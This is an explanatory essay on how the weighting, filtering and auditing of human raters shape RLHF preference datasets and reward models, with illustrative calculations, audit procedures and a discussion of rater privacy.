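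The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The total is 28 of the 150 prompts, almost exactly the reported figure, so 18.6% is probably the share of prompts on which the two halves would give opposite verdicts. The abstract also reports that filtering shifts the average score by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Even these smaller effects are large for a filter meant to remove noise.

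The raters in the inconsistent half were not obviously careless. Li and colleagues had hidden three attention checks among the prompts, each telling raters to give a score within a certain range, and had already excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any. The remaining raters also gave sensible scores to six test prompts, averaging 92 for the three harmful ones and 7 for the three benign ones.

A demographic check probably wouldn't have revealed the change in standards either. Traits such as age and politics barely predict inconsistency, so the consistent half should have much the same demographic makeup as the whole pool. Li and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% allowing for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity did give higher scores, and more educated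 people gave lower ones, but traits explained so little overall that recruiting a demographically balanced set of consistent raters probably wouldn't restore the views the filter removed.

### Whether strict scoring can look like consistency

The scale could explain part of the link. Scores can't exceed 100, so a rater who finds most prompts in a theme extremely harmful has little room to vary their scores.

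Two hypothetical raters differ only in strictness. The lenient one gives 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 to five prompts on a mild theme and 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 to five on a severe theme. The strict one scores each prompt 20 points higher, up to the maximum of 100.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the severe theme | 200 | 64 |
| Variance across all ten prompts | 1,100 | 861 |
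| Inconsistency ratio, severe theme | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Inconsistency ratio, mild theme | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent on the severe theme. On the mild theme, the strict rater looks slightly less consistent, because the ceiling shrinks the overall variance without affecting the mild scores. The strict rater's average ratio across both themes is still lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.18.

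How much of the real correlation this explains depends on how often raters scored near 100. Li and colleagues tried to avoid extremes, drawing 64% of their prompts from the middle three of 11 intended harm levels and only 1% from each end. But people's scores correlated only 0.59 with the intended levels, and one request to override a reactor's safety systems received an average score of 80. Random guesses missed the raters' scores by 38.6 points on average. If those guesses were spread evenly over the scale, evenly spread scores would have given an average miss of about 33 points, so many scores must have been near the ends.

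A ceiling effect is therefore plausible, though its size is unknown. Anyone with the data could check whether the correlation persists in themes where few scores are near 100. Either way, weighting by this measure favours strict raters. A developer might want a stricter standard for safety, where missing a harmful request can do more harm than refusing a harmless one, but should then choose that standard openly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

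### When a minority view looks like error

A consistency measure at least compares people with themselves. Weights based on agreement with others penalise unusual views directly.

Suppose 100 raters are all perfectly careful, but 80 hold one view and 20 hold another, and the two views lead to different labels on 30% of pairs. The developer weights each person by their average agreement with the pool, minus one half. The 80 agree with the pool 94% of the time and the 20 agree 76% of the time, so their weights are 0.44 and 0.26. The smaller group's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 13%. If the developer then recalculates agreement using the new weights, the smaller group's measured agreement falls further, and after more rounds its share settles at 11%, so it loses almost half its influence even though its members were as careful as the majority.

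CrowdTruth, a framework for assessing crowdsourced labels, also scores raters by their agreement with other raters, though it allows for ambiguous items. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) examined which groups agree with others about whether online comments are offensive. They compared each group's majority verdicts with everyone else's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On YouTube comments about US cable news, Democratic women scored 0.085, compared with 0.321 for all Democrats and 0.410 for all women. But on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, Democratic women scored 0.334, the second-highest of any group. The group that would lose weight may therefore change with the material, so a developer can't protect it by choosing in advance which group to monitor.

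Agreement within a group helps distinguish a shared outlook from carelessness, because careless raters should disagree with one another too. On the cable-news comments, Republican women's agreement was 0.170 among themselves and 0.118 with everyone else, a wider gap than random groups of raters would usually show. Both figures are low, so the women also disagreed a great deal with one another. But some of their disagreement with the other raters probably reflects views the women share.

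Filters that ignore agreement can also change who is in the pool. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They then removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Subtracting the final pool from the original one shows whom they removed:

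| Group | Original raters | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |

If the filter had nothing to do with gender, a gap this wide between men and women would occur only about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because comparing several traits will often turn up an unusual result by chance. The men may also have been less careful, in which case the filter worked as intended. It reduced men's share of the pool modestly, from 50% to 45%. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

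Their results also show that the choice of agreement measure matters. Latine raters had the highest agreement within their group on a measure that corrects for chance, while white raters had the highest when agreement was measured by the share of people who chose the most popular answer. A developer who rewarded agreement within groups would favour different people depending on the measure.

### Keeping raters' judgments separate

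One way to protect unusual views is to stop assuming that everyone shares the same preferences. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater a reliability β:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

The scores a and b are the same for everyone, so the model can represent an unusual rater only as an unreliable one. For example, a rater who holds a different view on 30% of clear-cut pairs and a rater who guesses on 60% of them both match the shared ranking 70% of the time. They get a similarly low β, though the first rater's labels all express a real preference.

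Newer versions let β vary with the type of prompt, so a rater can have more weight on medicine than on poetry. Personalised reward models go further and score the same answer differently for different people or groups.

PluriHarms provides some evidence that individual differences are real enough to model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores on 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the pool's average scores instead. Individual scores led to better predictions than averages even with only ten examples. Random carelessness would not be predictable, although some of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale.

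Using a separate model for each rater prevents a minority view from being mistaken for error, but the developer still has to decide how much influence that view should have on a chat model's answers when the rater models disagree. As Liu and colleagues point out, the chat model could aim for the average preference, the preferences of a particular group, those of the current user, or a compromise that no group finds very bad.

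### Fewer effective voices

Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. If everyone labels the same number of pairs, the effective number of raters can be calculated as before, using each person's share of the total weight instead of their share of the labels. If 10 raters have weight 10 and 90 have weight 1, each of the 10 has about 5.3% of the total weight and each of the 90 has about 0.5%, so the effective number is about 33. The personal leanings of these 100 raters therefore cancel out only as well as those of about 33 equally weighted raters.

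Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many labels each person supplies. Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful people in general consider a certain kind of answer, on a 100-point scale. People's real opinions differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten careful raters' scores typically stray from their own opinions by 10 points, and the other 90 raters' scores stray by 30. If these slips are random, the typical errors in the estimated average opinion are:

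| Labels per rater | Error with equal weights | Error with weights of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

Giving careful raters more weight improves the estimate slightly when each person gives one label, but makes it worse when each person gives 10 or more. At that point, averaging a hurried person's labels measures their opinion almost as well as averaging a careful person's, and most of the remaining error comes from too few people having a real influence on the estimate.

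This result does not hold for every use of preference data. A rater who always clicks the middle of the scale reveals no opinion, however many labels they give. When the goal is to correctly label individual pairs that have a right answer, accurate raters should get the much larger weights derived in crowdsourcing theory.

### Whose standards the model learns

Even a careful rater has to decide what "better" means. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares this freedom with the discretion of judges. In its example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer might urge a visit to the doctor and mention depression, diabetes or a brain tumour, while another might reassure the user and recommend sleep. The rater's choice depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and keeping the user calm, but the label records only which answer they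 chose.

If one rater's labels count ten times as much as another's, so does the way that rater prioritises principles. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce raters' priorities. Unlike a judge, the rater gives no reasons, and nobody can appeal the rater's decisions. A deployed model can then repeat the resulting preference across millions of conversations.

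Giving a few raters much more weight would amplify their particular tastes, such as a preference for long answers or frequent warnings. The InstructGPT experiment suggests that this danger is limited when weights are equal, since its reward models lost little accuracy on unseen raters. Concentrating weight also increases the damage one person can do by misreading the instructions, leaving the project or acting in bad faith.

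Developers often look for careful raters by comparing their labels with those of researchers or in-house experts, which makes the experts' judgment the standard. In DICES, the label from Google's trust and safety experts differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Random errors at similar rates on both sides should have produced a much more even split, so the experts either applied a stricter standard or noticed problems that most of the crowd missed. Choosing raters who match the experts would tend to select stricter people in the first case and more observant people in the second, and a developer can't tell which from the agreement score alone.

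Deferring to experts makes sense on some questions. Google's experts write the rating guidelines, so they should know whether an answer breaks a rule against endorsing brands. A company is also accountable for what its model does, so it has reason to set the standard itself. But knowing the guidelines doesn't give anyone special authority to judge whether a joke demeans a group they don't belong to.

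### The case for unequal weights

Weighting every label equally is also a choice, and it gives more influence to raters who label more. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so equal weights per label gave them about as much influence as the other 51 combined. A developer who wants every rater to have the same influence has to give less weight to each label from a prolific rater.

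Equal weights also let labels from inattentive raters dilute everyone's views, including those of minorities. Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a religious group and strongly prefer answers that describe its customs correctly. The others don't notice the difference and choose evenly between the answers, so the correct description wins 55% of comparisons. If half of all raters, inside and outside the group, click at random, it wins only 52.5%. The developer would then need about 1,600 labels to put that result two standard errors above 50%. If the developer could identify and discard the random labels, it would need to collect only about 800.

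Random labels can make a minority view look more common than it is. If opinion is split 80–20 and half the raters click at random, the smaller side appears to have 35% support. But random clicking would add support to any less popular answer, including a plainly bad one, so it is no substitute for representing the minority.

Equal weighting can also leave a minority without influence. If the developer reduces several labels to a majority verdict, a group making up 20% of raters will usually be outvoted on every pair where it disagrees with the rest. To preserve the group's view, the developer has to keep the individual labels, or at least the number of votes on each side.

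In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) criticise the idea that developers should keep every label on subjective questions because no opinion is more valid than another. People misread instructions and get tired on those questions too, so some labels don't reflect anyone's opinion. Kraus and Kroll prefer to prevent such errors with clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks. Unlike weighting, this can improve everyone's labels without changing whose opinions count.

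### Checkable and contested judgments

The case for giving careful raters more weight is strongest when a question has an answer that people can check. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document are at one end, where disagreement means somebody is wrong. Tasks such as identifying an object in a blurry photograph come next, since good guidelines settle most cases but leave some ambiguous. Tasks such as recognising sexist language are at the far end, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs, and disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

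Trying to eliminate disagreement in that last group can make ratings consistent but nonsensical. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers' rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Raters who followed those rules carefully would have earned high reliability scores while giving answers that few viewers would accept.

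For factual questions, a developer can weight raters by their accuracy on verified answers. This poses little risk to minority views, because someone who correctly spots a false claim earns weight even if most people miss it. On contested questions, it is safer to discard only labels that show no sign of a real judgment, such as those from people who fail explicit attention checks, and then weight the remaining raters equally. Filtering by consistency scores is riskier, because in PluriHarms it would have shifted the standard of harm.

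Many judgments combine questions of fact with questions of opinion. The DICES raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, including whether it contained demonstrably false theories and whether it incited hatred. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater answered yes to any of them. A single weight based on how well a rater spots misinformation would also amplify that rater's opinions about hatred. If the answers are kept separate, a developer can weight the answers about false theories by each rater's accuracy and count the answers about hatred equally. An ordinary preference label records only which answer the rater preferred, so the developer has to ask about factual accuracy separately when collecting the data.

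## How to audit a dataset for dependence on a few raters

A developer can find out whether its dataset depends on a few raters, but only if it starts keeping the right records before labelling begins. No single check covers all three claims about a few raters.

| Step | What it tests | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Record who made each label, when and under which instructions | Nothing by itself | Planning before collection |
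| Plot cumulative label share | Label share | Rater identifiers |
| Estimate each rater's accuracy | Information share | Shared and repeated items |
| Retrain without a group, then without as many other labels | Result dependence | Identifiers and computing time |
| Test on raters absent from training | Whether the removal results can be trusted | A separate set of raters |
| Break the changes down by topic and group | Result dependence on particular subjects | Enough test pairs per topic |
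| Add up the influence of each rater's labels | Result dependence, roughly | Trusted test labels |

### What to record

Each label needs a random code that identifies the rater, a timestamp, and the version of the instructions and interface. Without the version, a rater who joined after the company clarified its instructions may look more careful than one who left before then. The record should also show which side of the screen each answer appeared on, so that the team can spot raters who favour one side.

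The rater's vendor and team matter too, because colleagues who share training and working conditions may make the same mistakes. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

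Overlap and repeats also need planning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in separate sessions, rewording some of them and randomising the order of answers. They argue that even a small repeated subset would be informative, but the most widely used RLHF datasets lack such repeats.

A developer can instead limit how many samples each person labels from the start. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected preferences about how AI agents handle private information, let each person label only six. This prevented anyone from dominating the dataset, but six labels are far too few to measure a person's accuracy. At 73% agreement, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points.

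### Label share and accuracy

Suppose a company has 40 raters and 40,000 training pairs with one label each. Every rater has also judged the same 200 additional pairs, mixed into their normal work. The company's researchers have checked the facts in these shared pairs and settled on an answer for each. The company does not train on the shared pairs.

The team first sorts the raters by number of labels and plots the running total. The five busiest supplied 16,000 labels, or 40%, so the effective number of raters is at most about 24.

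The raters match the researchers' answers 73% of the time on average. At that rate, one person's score on all 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3 points. The team splits the pairs in half, picks the five raters who score highest on one half, and scores them again on the other. Those five average 83% on the first half and 77% on the second. Luck inflated the first figure, so the team uses the second. The other 35 raters average 72% on the second half.

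The five top-rated people supplied 12,000 training labels, 30% of the total. By the (2p − 1)² measure, with accuracies of 77% for them and 72% for the other raters, they supplied about 39% of the information. Given chance variation in their scores alone, that share could plausibly be from 32% to 46%. They are more accurate than the other raters, but they don't supply most of the information.

### The volume-matched removal test

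To test how much the results depend on the top five raters, the team retrains the reward model twice, once without those raters' 12,000 labels and once without 12,000 labels drawn at random from the other 35 raters. The second run is a control, because a model trained on 28,000 labels will usually be worse than one trained on 40,000, whoever made the missing labels. Only the difference between the two retrained models measures dependence on the top five.

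The control labels should come from prompts similar to those the top five raters labeled. If the top five did most of the coding questions, removing random labels from everyone else would mostly remove easier material. The team can match labels on topic, the difference in quality between the two answers, and the version of the instructions. If raters ranked several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT, the team should remove whole rankings, because the pairs within a ranking are closely related.

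The team should repeat each condition with different random draws and starting points. *Aligning to Illusions*, for example, trained its smaller reward model five times at each level of label flipping and its larger one three times.

The company's full dataset gives 72.0% accuracy on 5,000 test pairs. The table shows what happens when the team removes each group:

| Group removed | Labels removed | Accuracy without the group | Accuracy without as many matched labels | Difference, with 95% interval |
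|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five top-rated raters | 12,000 | 71.0% | 71.2% | 0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.9) |
| Five most prolific raters | 16,000 | 70.9% | 70.8% | −0.1 points (−0.8 to 0.6) |
| Five lowest-rated raters | 3,000 | 72.1% | 71.8% | −0.3 points (−0.9 to 0.3) |

Most of the loss from removing the top five raters comes from having less data, rather than from dependence on those raters. Removing them lowers the score by a full point, while removing 12,000 other labels lowers it by 0.8 points. The remaining 0.2 points could easily be chance. Similarly, removing the prolific raters lowers the score by 1.1 points, slightly less than removing the same number of other people's labels.

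Removing the lowest-rated raters does no harm, while removing 3,000 matched labels from other raters lowers the score by 0.2 points. The lowest-rated raters' labels may therefore be worth less than other people's, but the interval includes zero, so this result would be a poor reason to fire anyone.

The result for the top five is still compatible with an effect of up to 0.9 points. A company that cares about effects that small needs more test pairs and more training runs. If a group supplied more than half the labels, the company can't run the full control, because the other raters didn't supply enough labels to match. It can instead remove a smaller, equal number of labels from the group and from the other raters.

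Accuracy can also miss damage to a reward model. The team should compare the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, which fell much faster than accuracy in *Aligning to Illusions*. It should also check how strongly scores correlate with answer length. In the same experiments, that correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped. If removing a group strengthens the correlation, the group's labels may have been keeping the model from rewarding length.

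### Why the test needs different raters

The company's test labels come from ten people who supplied no training labels. If the top five had also labelled 30% of the test pairs, removing them from training would have made them look important even if they were no better than anyone else.

InstructGPT's reward models were about 2.8 points less accurate at predicting the preferences of raters who weren't in the training data, and a loss of that size on 30% of the test pairs would lower overall accuracy by about 0.8 points. The matched control wouldn't correct for this drop, because random removal leaves some labels from every rater in the training data.

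Geva and colleagues recommend keeping training and test raters separate for a similar reason. They also added the writer's identifier to each example, which raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A team could run the same check on preference labels with one extra training run.

New raters from the same workforce may still share its biases, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the test won't reveal shared biases. Some test raters should therefore come from another vendor, and some test pairs should have answers that the researchers have verified.

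### Topics and individual raters

An overall score can also hide a large change in a small part of the data. The company's test set covers 12 topics and includes 250 medical pairs. Accuracy on these pairs is 64% without the top five and 70% without matched labels, a difference of 6 points with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. Because medical pairs make up 5% of the test set, they contribute only 0.3 points to the overall difference.

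If the 12 topics are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a difference this convincing by luck. The team therefore collects 1,000 new medical pairs and scores the same models on them. The difference is 5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 7. The company depends on its top raters for medical questions, though not for the dataset as a whole.

The team could also check whether the model gets worse at predicting the choices of particular groups, such as older users or speakers of a second language. Ten test raters are far too few for this, because the choices of a group of two or three people mostly reflect individual taste.

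To find out which of the five raters matter for medical questions, the team could retrain without each one in turn. Influence functions, the shortcut used to find the decisive leaderboard votes, give a first estimate with less compute. With them, the team estimates how much each training label raises or lowers the error on verified medical pairs, then adds up the estimates for each rater.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* indicates how long this would take. For 100,000 training pairs, preparing compressed records of how each label affects the model took 11.1 hours. Computing the influences then took 92 seconds, and adding them up by rater would take almost no extra time. In the paper's tests, as few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect biased labels, but they had to resemble the training data. The method ranked a label biased towards length above an unbiased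 one 80% of the time with suitable pairs, but only 62% of the time with pairs from another dataset.

High influence doesn't prove that a label is wrong, either. When people checked the 100 most harmful-looking labels in Anthropic's data, they judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. A company that punished raters for every suspect label would often punish good work.

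Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether such sums predict what happens after retraining. They added up influence by worker on MNLI, where crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. The sums had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre, with the actual effect of removing a worker's examples. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. These differences between genres support checking topics individually. The model was a simple classifier, so the method may be less accurate for a large reward model.

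The sums also tended to underestimate the effect of removing a whole group. Suppose ten raters all reject answers with invented sources. Removing any one of them changes the model little because the other nine still reject those answers, but removing all ten changes it a great deal, so a small sum doesn't show that a group is dispensable. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that in some cases a group's influence is exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences.

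The company uses the sums only to decide whom to test. Two of the five stand out. The company retrains without those two, again with a matched control, and finds that they account for 4 of the 5 points on the new medical pairs. Both are former nurses, so the company can recruit more people with medical training or ask the two to help write guidelines for the other raters.

### Checking for changes in raters' state

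A high scorer may have had shorter shifts or less distressing material than other raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose audit framework addresses this possibility, note that preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater identifier. The datasets rarely include workload, breaks, time on task, support for raters, the material a rater saw earlier or how the company assigned the work. Companies would have to record these to test directly whether strain affects judgments.

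When a dataset lacks direct records of session length and exposure to distressing prompts, the framework estimates them. It approximates session length from the gaps between timestamps, and exposure roughly from the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. A team can then check whether a rater's choices drift during a session, and whether many raters change at the same time. If the drift disappears after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, there is weaker evidence that strain caused it.

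Outsiders can apply another part of the framework to a finished model. They put 200 prompts to it, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. They collect at least five answers per prompt, then repeat the run without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One measure is

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

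Validating sentences affirm the user's feelings, and redirecting sentences suggest coping strategies or other help. An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3. If strained raters reward immediate comfort, the score should be much higher on prompts about distress than on neutral ones.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that raters' strain was the cause, because a company may deliberately train its model to be comforting. The planned pilot can't identify the cause either, because it compares three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B, whose developers used GPT-4o to rate newly generated pairs.

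### What outsiders can check

How thoroughly outsiders can audit a dataset depends on how much detail the developer releases about its labels. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels. A dataset may contain only a final label for each item, the split of votes, every rater's label under an anonymous code, or those labels along with information about the raters' backgrounds. Calculating label share or removing a rater requires at least the anonymous codes.

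In a dataset of emotions in text, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that 27 of 82 raters had very low agreement with the majority label for disgust. Those 27 may have been careless or may have understood disgust differently, but nobody could have found them from the final labels without the rater codes.

| Public dataset | Identifies raters? | Several raters per item? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
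| MultiPref | Yes | Yes, four | Label share, individual agreement, removal and influence |
| PRISM | Yes | Rarely | Label share, removal and a few accidental repeats |
| PluriHarms | Yes | Yes, 100 | Individual agreement on harm scores, but not preference pairs |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | Yes | Rarely | Each worker's share of the attacks |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Yes, three to five | Average agreement |
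| Arena's released votes | Not according to its FAQ | No | Influence of single votes |

MultiPref is the best candidate for the volume-matched removal test, but its size limits what the test could detect because ten average raters supplied only about 4% of the labels. Outside preference data, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) collects eight public datasets that identify who gave each label, for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

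Outsiders could learn more from documentation, even without access to individual labels. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a questionnaire for dataset developers, covers how they chose and paid raters, how they measured quality, and how the final labels relate to individual answers. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, includes a completed questionnaire. *Croissant* (2024) describes a machine-readable format for such information, with fields for the labelling platform and raters' demographics. An extension, described in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), also covers the labelling process and the instructions.

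Developers leave out much of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, but they gave information on rater training for only 19% and released the instructions for 34%. Studies that used raters to evaluate models reported less than studies that used them to build datasets.

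Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend a minimum for reporting that includes the number of raters and items, but not how the work was divided among the raters. The questions in *CrowdWorkSheets* don't cover this either. Developers could report the share of labels from the five busiest raters and the effective number of raters. In a large pool, these figures would rarely identify anyone.

### Privacy and fair treatment of raters

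The records that make an audit possible also let a company monitor its workers closely. Replacing names with codes is the usual first precaution. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, the researchers replaced workers' Mechanical Turk identifiers with random ones before release. A platform identifier can link a worker's answers across many unrelated projects.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk if the codes are random and the timestamps imprecise. Its raters are mostly medical professionals who agreed to take part, so the argument may not hold for crowdworkers who judge personal or political material. Imprecise timestamps also prevent checks for changes within a session. A company can keep exact times for its own audit and publish only the order of the labels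 and the minutes since each session began.

Codes protect raters' identities less when the raters also write text. Geva and colleagues trained a model to recognise the five busiest CommonsenseQA writers, and it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Someone who recognises a rater's style in one prompt could use the code to find everything else that person wrote or judged.

Raters should also know what the company records and be able to withdraw. For *dopanim* (2024), a set of over 52,000 labels for animal pictures, the researchers gave their 20 raters a document explaining their rights under European data protection law, and kept only information related to the task. To find the labels of a rater who withdraws, the company needs a key linking names to codes. It can store the key separately and tell raters when it will destroy the key, after which they can no longer withdraw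 their labels.

Records of breaks, stress and exposure to distressing material are more sensitive still. A company could use them to move people off harmful work before their health suffers, or to drop people who need more breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure may improve the data as well as the raters' wellbeing. If raters think the records will count against them, they have a reason to hide strain and rush through repeated items, which would also spoil the audit. The people who decide on pay and dismissal should therefore not have access to individual audit scores.
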